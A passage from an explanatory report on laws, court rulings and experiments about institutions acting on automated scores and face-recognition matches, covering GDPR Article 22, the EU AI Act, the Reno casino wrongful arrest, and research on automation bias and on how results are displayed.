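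Chicago's inspector general found that some officers had cited the frequency of alerts in an area among their reasons for stopping or searching someone. That frequency does not link the person stopped to a gunshot, and it depends on where the city put its microphones, which covered only 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts.

A police encounter can be deadly even when the alert is correct. In March 2021, Chicago police responded to a ShotSpotter alert for shots that had in fact been fired. An officer chased 13-year-old Adam Toledo and fatally shot him less than a second after he dropped a handgun.

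## Laws against acting on a score alone

The judges in the gunshot cases looked for something beyond the alert, but each ruling covered a single stop. European and some American legislators have turned the same idea into general rules that forbid institutions to make a serious decision about a person based on an automated result alone.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The broadest of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. All three exceptions require safeguards, which for contracts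 and consent include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company that calculates scores can say that it decides nothing, and a bank that buys them can say that its staff decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers make the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

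In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The judges held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To show that the score significantly affected the person, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. They also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

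Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out that a finding of fact turned the score into a decision. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on how often each bank departs from it. In the German breast screening study, radiologists kept their own assessment after about half of the safety-net alerts, so the software was not deciding those cases. A bank that turns down 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores is in a different position. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether a bank follows a score out of habit or because it has checked the score's accuracy.

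According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then returned to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German statute supplied an exception. The EU judges had added that any such statute must include its own safeguards, such as sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors. This requirement is the closest Article 22 comes to a standard for the quality of the evidence.

### What has followed in the EU

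The next ruling concerned a customer whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the assessment firm must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it may help to tell him how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much he can see. In Michigan, a description of the procedure would have let claimants spot the error at once, because they would have learned that the agency had averaged their wages.

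In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, asked for clearer wording. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member governments seem to have listened, as their first draft appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

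A later draft, proposed by the Council of the EU (2026) in June, kept one loosening of the rules. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it, and the company would only have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Today an online lender with staff who could read the applications will struggle to argue that automation is necessary. Under the draft it could refuse people automatically and offer a human review to those who ask, much as platforms handle complaints under the Digital Services Act. A right to review helps only people who use it, and most of those accused in Michigan never appealed.

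The governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl expects that to happen in February, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

### Britain's 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has now changed it more than EU governments propose to. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An institution may now take most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, obtain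 human intervention and contest the result. The ban with exceptions now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act is better than the old article on one point. It treats a decision as solely automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. An official who approves whatever the screen shows should therefore not count as meaningfully involved. Ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, and the data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March.

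The police version of these rules covers only decisions with adverse effects. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, the test is whether the process gives a human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision, so a process would pass even if an officer who could have looked at the case never did. The Act on bank checks for benefit claimants relies on ministers' assurance that an official will decide.

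### Face recognition under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has stricter rules for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The Act distinguishes live use from later searches of recorded images.

| | Live use by police in public places | Later searches by police |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Finding victims of certain crimes and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Any purpose linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat or a particular missing person |
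| Authorisation | From a judge or independent authority beforehand; in an emergency police must ask within 24 hours | Beforehand or within 48 hours, when searching for a particular suspect or convicted person |
| Adverse legal decisions | Never solely on the output | Never solely on the output |
| Confirmation by two people | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |

Under the confirmation rule in Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This covers any action, including a visit or a stop, whereas the "solely" rule covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect. But a country can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum work, where a wrong match does the most harm, if its law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

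Another large exception for later searches lets police make the first identification of a possible suspect without authorisation, if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. A search that starts from a shop camera's picture of a thief, the kind that led to several wrongful arrests in America, would normally qualify. Article 26, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, still bans adverse decisions based solely on the result. In live use, according to the European Commission, police must stop at once and delete the results if the authority rejects an emergency request.

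The rules take effect at different times. The limits on live use have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The two-person rule and the rules on later searches were due in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they already had. A 2016 directive already restricts solely automated police decisions in much the same way as Article 22.

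### State laws on face matches

No federal statute in the United States bars an arrest based on a face match alone, though a federal judge in Osorio's case read the Constitution as barring one. Some states have passed laws that do. Alabama's Senate Bill 56, enacted in 2022, forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for an arrest or for probable cause. Maryland's Senate Bill 182, in force since October 2024, also requires the additional evidence to be "independently obtained".

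Those two words could matter when police use a photo lineup. Under Alabama's wording, a detective could put the software's candidate in the lineup and count the witness's choice as the other evidence. In Maryland, a defence lawyer could argue that the police obtained the witness's choice only because of the search.

A rule against "sole" reliance also sets no minimum strength for the other evidence. In the British test results discussed earlier, a candidate in a search for a Black woman might be the right person only 32% of the time. Adding a lineup with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 would raise that to 37%. An arrest based on both would satisfy Alabama's rule, but an arrest based only on a match that was right 99.9% of the time would not.

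### The argument for these rules

The case for such laws has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A score reflects only the facts its designers chose to include, so it may omit one that would change the answer for this person.
2. The person often knows the missing fact, but can supply it only if the institution explains the decision and somebody with authority listens.
3. To punish or accuse people is to hold them responsible for something they did, and a statistic about similar people is the wrong kind of ground for that, however high the probability.
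4. An institution should therefore not take a severe measure against a person on a score alone.

The cases support the first two premises well. A bank balance above the benefit limit may belong to a relative, and a driver with a "suspicious" travel pattern may have a pamphlet from a whiskey museum that helps explain the trip. But these premises justify a hearing more than a human review of the file, because a reviewer who never contacts the person won't learn the missing fact either.

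The third premise comes from the proof paradox, which the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). In her example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs Smith to swerve and crash. She cannot tell its colour. The town has two taxi companies, and Red Cab runs six of every ten taxis on the road that night, so the probability that a Red Cab driver was to blame is 60%. A civil court needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay.

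Now suppose that the companies are the same size and a witness who names the right colour 60% of the time says the taxi was red. The probability is again 60%, but most people find this evidence more acceptable. Over 100 such accidents, the two kinds of evidence produce equally many mistakes:

| Evidence | Red Cab pays | Wrongly | Green Cab pays | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of taxis (60 red, 40 green) | 100 times | 40 | Never | 0 |
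| Witness (50 red, 50 green) | 50 times | 20 | 50 times | 20 |

Thomson's explanation is that the witness's evidence is causally connected to the accident. If the witness is right, she says "red" because the taxi was red. The share of taxis on the road would have been the same whichever company's driver had caused the crash. Later philosophers and lawyers added that a court relying on market share would never make Green Cab pay, however badly its drivers drove.

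This distinction divides the AI outputs in this report's cases differently from the laws. A welfare risk score built from an applicant's addresses and earlier benefits is like the share of taxis, because those facts would be the same whether or not she had made a false statement. A face match is more like the witness, since a correct match is returned because the person's face was in the picture. Thomson's argument therefore gives little reason to reject an accurate face match. The unknown base rate and the look-alikes in a large gallery are better reasons. The argument also does not apply where nobody is being blamed, so a woman whose mammogram score leads to a biopsy has no grounds to complain that the evidence was only statistical.

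### Two objections and the replies

Defenders of scores can answer that the alternative is often worse. Suppose police arrest 1,000 people based on a score that is right 90% of the time, and another 1,000 based on lineup choices that are right 40% of the time, as in the earlier lineup example. The first group includes 100 innocent people and the second includes 600. A law that bars only the first kind of arrest would allow the method that leads to more wrongful arrests.

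The usual reply is that institutions rarely know that a score is right 90% of the time. Under the invented losses from the example with three responses, a rule that forces a check adds 13.1 to the loss if the probability really is 90%, but reduces it by 21.4 if the score is overconfident and the true probability is 40%. The rule is worth having if the chance of such overconfidence is above 38%, or above about 14% if acting wrongly is twice as bad.

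A legal ban is therefore easiest to defend where the action is severe and nobody has compared the scores with outcomes, as in Michigan. It is harder to defend where an institution has good records of how its scores compare with outcomes. Neither the German court's version of the rule nor the EU's makes this distinction, because a score remains subject to Article 22 however thoroughly it has been tested.

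The other objection is that the human reviewer these laws require adds hardly any information when shown only what the software saw. In the earlier example, an officer's agreement raised the probability of a match only from 1% to 1.6%. The AI Act requires a second officer to judge separately, and if she is as accurate as the first, her agreement raises the probability to 2.5%. If she knows her colleague's answer, her agreement may add no information.

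Two reviewers keep out more wrong candidates than one. One officer would pass 60 of every 100 false pairs and 95 of every 100 true pairs, while two would pass 36 and about 90. Police would visit fewer innocent people, though a match that passed both reviews would still be weak evidence. If a reviewer is named, the person matched can also question them and a court can hold them responsible.

The stronger reply is that a human can gather new evidence, by phoning the claimant or asking where the suspect was. The laws allow this but don't require it. Article 22 gives people a right to state their view, but only after a decision that falls within an exception, and the AI Act's two reviewers can meet their duty without contacting anyone. Maryland's law comes closest to requiring new information.

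### Slobogin's proportionality and Kerr's objection to numbers

A ban on acting on a score alone sets a single threshold, but institutions have many levels of response. In *Privacy at Risk* (2007), Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor, offers a principle for all of them, that the justification for a search or seizure should be roughly proportionate to its intrusiveness. He objects that American law requires probable cause for most of what the courts call a search and often no justification for the rest. Under his principle, police would need some justification even to run a face through a database, more to stop the person, and still more to arrest them.

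The formula for a single threshold gives the same order. Suppose missing the culprit counts as a loss of 10, and an innocent person loses 0.1 from a database search, 3 from a street stop and 90 from an arrest. The thresholds are then about 1%, 23% and 90%. The threshold also depends on the harm from doing nothing, which the basic form of Slobogin's principle leaves out. He allows an exception for serious and imminent danger, and a report of a gun at a school is an obvious example.

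Slobogin is willing to attach rough percentages to the levels. Orin Kerr, another American scholar of criminal procedure, argues against that in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2012). A judge reading a warrant application sees only the facts that the officer chose to write down. She can use her experience to notice what is missing, such as an obvious step the officer skipped, but a percentage would draw her attention to the stated facts and away from the gaps. Suppose an officer asks to search one room in a student hall and offers only a survey showing that 60% of the rooms contain drugs. The number is above half, but a sensible judge would wonder why he picked that room and why he knows nothing about the student.

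Kerr's argument applies well to face searches. A warrant application might give a match a score of 99% without mentioning that the software searched millions of photographs, or that the suspect has tattoos and the thief does not. But an application that leaves out a known error rate is also incomplete. Kerr's objection is strongest for facts that occur once, such as an informant's tip, because nobody can count how often such tips are right. Police can count how often software is right when it produces thousands of similar results, so the objection is weaker there.

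His argument is also aimed at the courts. A police chief who sets a match threshold has to choose a number, and the British forces that reversed theirs in 2024 were arguing about what that number should be. A judge could ask for the software's hit rate on similar searches, as Justice Kagan suggested for traffic stops, and still refuse the warrant because the officer never checked where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

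## How a result is displayed and how people read it

Kerr feared that a percentage would mislead the judge who reads a warrant application, but a police officer sees the percentage before the judge does. On 17 September 2023 an officer in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger at a casino after staff said their face recognition software had found a "100% match" with a man they had banned. Killinger had shown a valid driving licence in his own name, and his fingerprints later proved he was not the banned man.

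### The Reno arrest

Killinger, a UPS lorry driver, had been playing craps at the Peppermill casino. The software matched him to a man called M.E. in the court papers, whom the casino had barred about six months earlier for sleeping on the premises. *Complaint*, by Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2025), describes what followed and quotes at length from the officer's body camera. A guard called Killinger "Mike", looked at his licence, apologised and backed off. Moments later other guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and took him to the security office.

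Officer Richard Jager checked both men's licences with the police department. Both were valid, and neither man had a criminal record. M.E.'s licence described somebody five years older and 50 pounds lighter, with hazel eyes instead of blue. It also lacked the entries that allowed Killinger to pull double and triple trailers, which Jager confirmed when Killinger asked him to look. Jager told his supervisor he had a feeling that somebody at the motor vehicle department had supplied Killinger with a second identity. The supervisor advised arresting Killinger and having his fingerprints checked.

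Killinger offered to show a pay slip, but Jager replied that only fingerprints would settle the matter. A trespasser would normally get a written citation, but Jager took Killinger to jail because, he said, he could not identify him. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody.

The claims about the case rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Jager repeatedly cited a 100% match | Body-camera footage |
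| Jager had no training in face recognition | His testimony |
| The arrest needed corroboration and had none | His testimony, as the amended complaint reports it |
| Reno police accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification | His testimony |
| Jager falsely reported that Killinger had shown conflicting identification | Allegation |
| Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests on face matches | Allegation |

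*AI facial-recognition lawsuit* (Conrad and Hackbarth, 2026) reports that Jager testified in January 2026 and apologised to Killinger. It also reports that in September 2025, after Killinger had sued, Reno police held a training session that taught that a face match alone does not give probable cause.

In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. She gave Jager qualified immunity for the arrest, but claims of excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricated evidence continue, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*. The casino had already settled for an undisclosed sum. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since backed Killinger, according to Burt's (2026) September report, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party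 LFR*. The city's liability now depends largely on how it trained its officers, according to Burt's (2026) *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

### What "100%" could mean

Nobody has publicly named the supplier of the casino's software, so outsiders cannot tell where the figure came from. It may have been a similarity score at the top of its scale, a rounded number, or the guards' way of saying that the software had flagged him. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* points out that face recognition never gives certainty, so the figure cannot have been the probability that Killinger was M.E.

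The probability that an alert is correct depends on how many banned people walk in. Suppose that 10,000 people enter a casino in a day, two of them banned, and that the software flags 90% of banned visitors and one in 5,000 of the others. It will produce about 1.8 correct alerts a day and two false ones, so fewer than half of its alerts will be correct, regardless of the number on the screen.

Taken literally, a probability of 100% also makes all other evidence irrelevant, because the odds are infinite and stay infinite when multiplied by any likelihood ratio above zero. Anyone who believes the figure has to explain away a valid licence, as Jager did with his theory about the motor vehicle department. With any lower figure, the licence should have counted heavily. Suppose that one banned person in 10,000 holds a second genuine licence in another name, while nearly every innocent visitor carries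 a licence in his own name. The likelihood ratio for the licence is then about 1 in 10,000, which reduces even a 99.9% probability of a match to about 9%.

Jager had doubts and told jail staff that he "kinda" believed Killinger. But in the passages that the complaint quotes, he repeated the 100% figure to a colleague, his supervisor, a second officer and a jail employee, and none of them asked what it measured. He also told Killinger that the computer had reached the same conclusion as his "feeble human brain". Since the software had picked Killinger for his resemblance to M.E., Jager's agreement that they looked alike added little evidence that they were the same person.

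### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers had measured this kind of agreement long before the Reno arrest. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, studied fingerprint examiners, who compare a crime-scene print with a computer-ranked list of candidates. As part of normal casework, they gave 23 examiners a total of 3,680 lists of 15 prints each and varied the position of the true match. The position affected how often examiners missed the match or called it inconclusive. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the correct print was further down.

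Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some first saw a label stating that a computer, or another person, had judged the pair to be the same or different people. The label moved ratings by a full step on the response scale. Human labels had as much influence as computer labels, although the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones.

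A reviewer's acceptance of a match is weaker evidence if she requires less resemblance, even if she can tell true pairs from false ones as well as before. Suppose that without a label she accepts 84% of true pairs and 16% of false ones, which gives her acceptance a likelihood ratio of about 5. Under the bell-curve model that psychologists use for such tasks, a large shift towards "same person" could make her accept 98% of true pairs and 50% of false ones, which would lower the ratio to about 2.

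Specialists with professional reputations to protect are susceptible to automation bias, as volunteers are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
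|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because the researchers chose which cases the AI got wrong, while real software makes most of its mistakes on cases that are also hard for people. Only five radiologists were very experienced.

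A smaller experiment suggests that the way a result is displayed can reduce the effect of AI errors. Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, showed 90 chest X-rays to six radiologists in four sessions, with invented AI results in three of them. Without AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases that the AI would wrongly clear. When the AI cleared those cases, they missed 33.0%. When the AI also outlined the suspicious area on the cases it did flag, they missed 20.7% of the wrongly cleared cases. One explanation is that an outline gives the reader something specific to check. But the AI wrongly cleared only four cases, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

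### Numbers, words and sets

Replacing "100% match" with a calibrated probability would remove one error, but it would not necessarily lead people to make better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make their decisions more accurate, partly because they had little information that the model lacked. An officer holding a suspect's licence does have such information, so a probability might help the officer more.

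A displayed number can also change how sure readers feel about their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and stayed there after the AI was removed. Telling people after each decision whether they had been right weakened the effect. Police officers rarely get such feedback, since a person they wrongly suspected usually just drops out of the case.

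The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions with answers from a fictional AI search tool. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version of the same doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of chatbot answers that came with the usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. Rewriting the explanations to match the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

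These results favour wording tied to a real probability over wording alone. Readers can interpret "possible match" in very different ways, and a cautious phrase on every result soon becomes routine. BI-RADS avoids both problems by tying each phrase to a percentage range and an action. A casino alert could follow the same pattern: "Possible match. About half of these alerts are wrong. Compare date of birth, height and eye colour." To state that error rate, the casino would first have to record how its alerts turned out.

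Another option is to show several possible answers. A method called conformal prediction lists as many answers as it needs for the list to contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases, so a long list signals an uncertain model. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with such lists than with fixed-length lists that offered the same guarantee. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2024) found that the lists helped with unusual images, especially when the lists were short, but on easy images they did no better than showing the model's top answers, and sometimes worse.

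The 95% guarantee holds only for cases like those used to set up the method. In a face search, the right person may not be in the gallery, so every lookalike on the list could be wrong. In a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*) found that people classified images better when they had to choose from the list than when they could overrule it. That result should not carry over to face searches, where a reviewer must always be able to answer "none of these".

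Shuffling the candidates would remove the cue that misled Dror's fingerprint examiners, but the search would take longer. An examiner who works down a ranked list and stops at the match usually stops early, but in a shuffled list of 15 she would look at eight prints on average. The extra time matters little before an accusation of murder, but a lot if it delays thousands of minor cases. A laboratory could shuffle only the top few candidates, which would save most of that time and still hide which one the computer ranked first.

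### Turnitin's hidden scores

Sometimes it is best not to display a weak result at all. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check essays for copying, added a detector of AI writing in 2023. Its percentage is easy to misread in the same way as the casino's. A score of 30% means that the software attributes about 30% of the eligible text to AI, not that there is a 30% chance the student cheated.

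Turnitin found that false positives were more common when its score was below 20%. At first it displayed these scores with an asterisk to warn that they were less reliable. In 2024 it stopped showing figures from 1% to 19%, so teachers now see only the asterisk, with no highlighted passages. A teacher who sees "12%" may start looking for the sentences AI wrote, even with a warning beside the number.

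Evidence from medicine supports withholding uncertain outputs. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists the probabilities that an AI model had calculated from chest X-rays. On average this did not improve their diagnoses, which got better when the model's predictions were confident and worse when they were uncertain. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same X-rays.

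Hiding weak scores doesn't make the remaining ones strong. Turnitin said that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents at scores of 20% or more. Vanderbilt University calculated that a 1% rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 it submitted in 2022, and it switched the detector off. Suppose that the software catches 85% of papers with substantial AI writing and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

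| Papers with substantial AI writing | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 63% |

A teacher who never sees weak scores may assume that the visible ones are safe to act on, when in an honest class more than a third of them could be wrong. Turnitin warns that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Hiding weak scores also hides some real cases, such as a student who had a chatbot write one paragraph in ten. Missing those cases is acceptable if the next step is an accusation of cheating, but a lower limit would make sense if the next step were only a conversation about drafts.

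Face searches can use a similar rule. Police in Indiana send search requests to the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, a state police office that shares intelligence between forces. If its analysts find no likely candidate, they report a negative result and do not send the images they examined, according to the center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026). A detective therefore cannot choose a suspect from the faces the analysts rejected.

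### Indiana's warning

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2019) required staff to attach a warning to any identification they gave a requester. The warning described the result as only "an investigative lead" and, in capital letters, as not a positive identification. Any connection between the person and the crime had to come from further investigation.

The 2026 version keeps these words in its rules for outside requests but drops the sentence ordering staff to attach them. It also adds a check before staff release a result. Once a second analyst agrees with the match, the first must carry out an initial background investigation and compare what it finds with the known facts of the case. This could rule out a candidate who was in prison on the day of the crime, or who is a foot too short to be the person sought. A background check can also mislead if analysts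 treat an old conviction as confirmation of the match, since many people in a gallery of arrest photographs have one.

Unlike the background check, the warning is identical on every result, so it cannot help a detective tell a strong lead from a poor one. It also describes what the result is not but omits how often such leads turn out to be right. A more useful warning would include the share of leads that were right in past searches with pictures of similar quality. To calculate this, the center would need the police forces it serves to report how their cases ended.

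Warnings have failed even when they reached the right person. In the Cleveland killing case, the detective accused of hiding a face search from the judge had been told that the result was only an investigative lead, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief by the ACLU and other groups. If that account is right, he understood the warning well enough to keep the search from the judge.

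Reno had no policy on face recognition, according to Biometric Update. A printed caution might have helped Jager, who had no training and was already uneasy, but it would have helped an officer who wanted to close the case less.

### Forced steps and what they cost

A procedure can require people to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as radiologists did in the Swedish and German screening studies. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this step in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The extra step did not make them slower.

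Recording a judgement before seeing the AI result protects the independence of the human opinion, but it can also make people stick to a mistake. Which effect matters more depends on the action that follows. For an arrest, the institution needs a second source of evidence, so independence matters more, even if it means rejecting a few good leads. For a sepsis alert, a doctor who sticks to her first impression may leave a sick patient untreated.

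*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, such as making them wait or give their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. An institution that judges a display by user satisfaction would probably remove the steps that help.

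Stronger barriers can do direct harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial that randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. For half of them, the ordering system almost completely blocked a dangerous combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic. Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The researchers still ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it.

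Blocks of this kind need a quick emergency override that records who used it and why. They should come before severe actions, not every time someone views a result. If nurses had to spend five minutes on a form for each of the 140,000 sepsis alerts at Yale's hospitals, the forms would take more than 11,000 hours. Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, so even an hour of paperwork for each would take only nine hours in total.

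For a face match, the form could ask what evidence links the person to the crime apart from the face, when the police obtained it, and which visible features differ from the picture. The software would not release a lineup or a draft warrant until an officer had answered. In Reno, the answer to the last question would have included age, weight, eye colour and height. Officers could still type "none" or copy an old answer, so a supervisor would have to read the forms. Printing the answers on the warrant application would let a judge read them too, and would make it harder to leave out the face search, as the Cleveland detective allegedly did.

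### Corrections that reach everybody

A display also has to change when the result does. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, but the officers never saw the cancellation. In Reno, the jail's fingerprint check identified Killinger, and staff replaced "John Doe" with his real name in the file, but the case continued. According to Keyser-Cooper, the city then prosecuted him for trespassing under his real name, although the casino had never barred anybody called Killinger. When his trial date arrived in November 2023, a prosecutor was still unwilling to drop the charge permanently. It was dismissed later.

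A system that lists everybody who received a result can send them the correction and ask for confirmation. Any step that depended on the result, such as a warrant or a charge, could stay frozen until somebody reviews it. The system can't track screenshots or phone calls, so anyone acting on an old copy should first have to check the result's current status. Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center policy requires staff to immediately purge from their records anyone confirmed to be innocent, but only once somebody notifies the center. Detectives would therefore have to report back when a lead proves wrong, even if they made no arrest and have no other reason to write.
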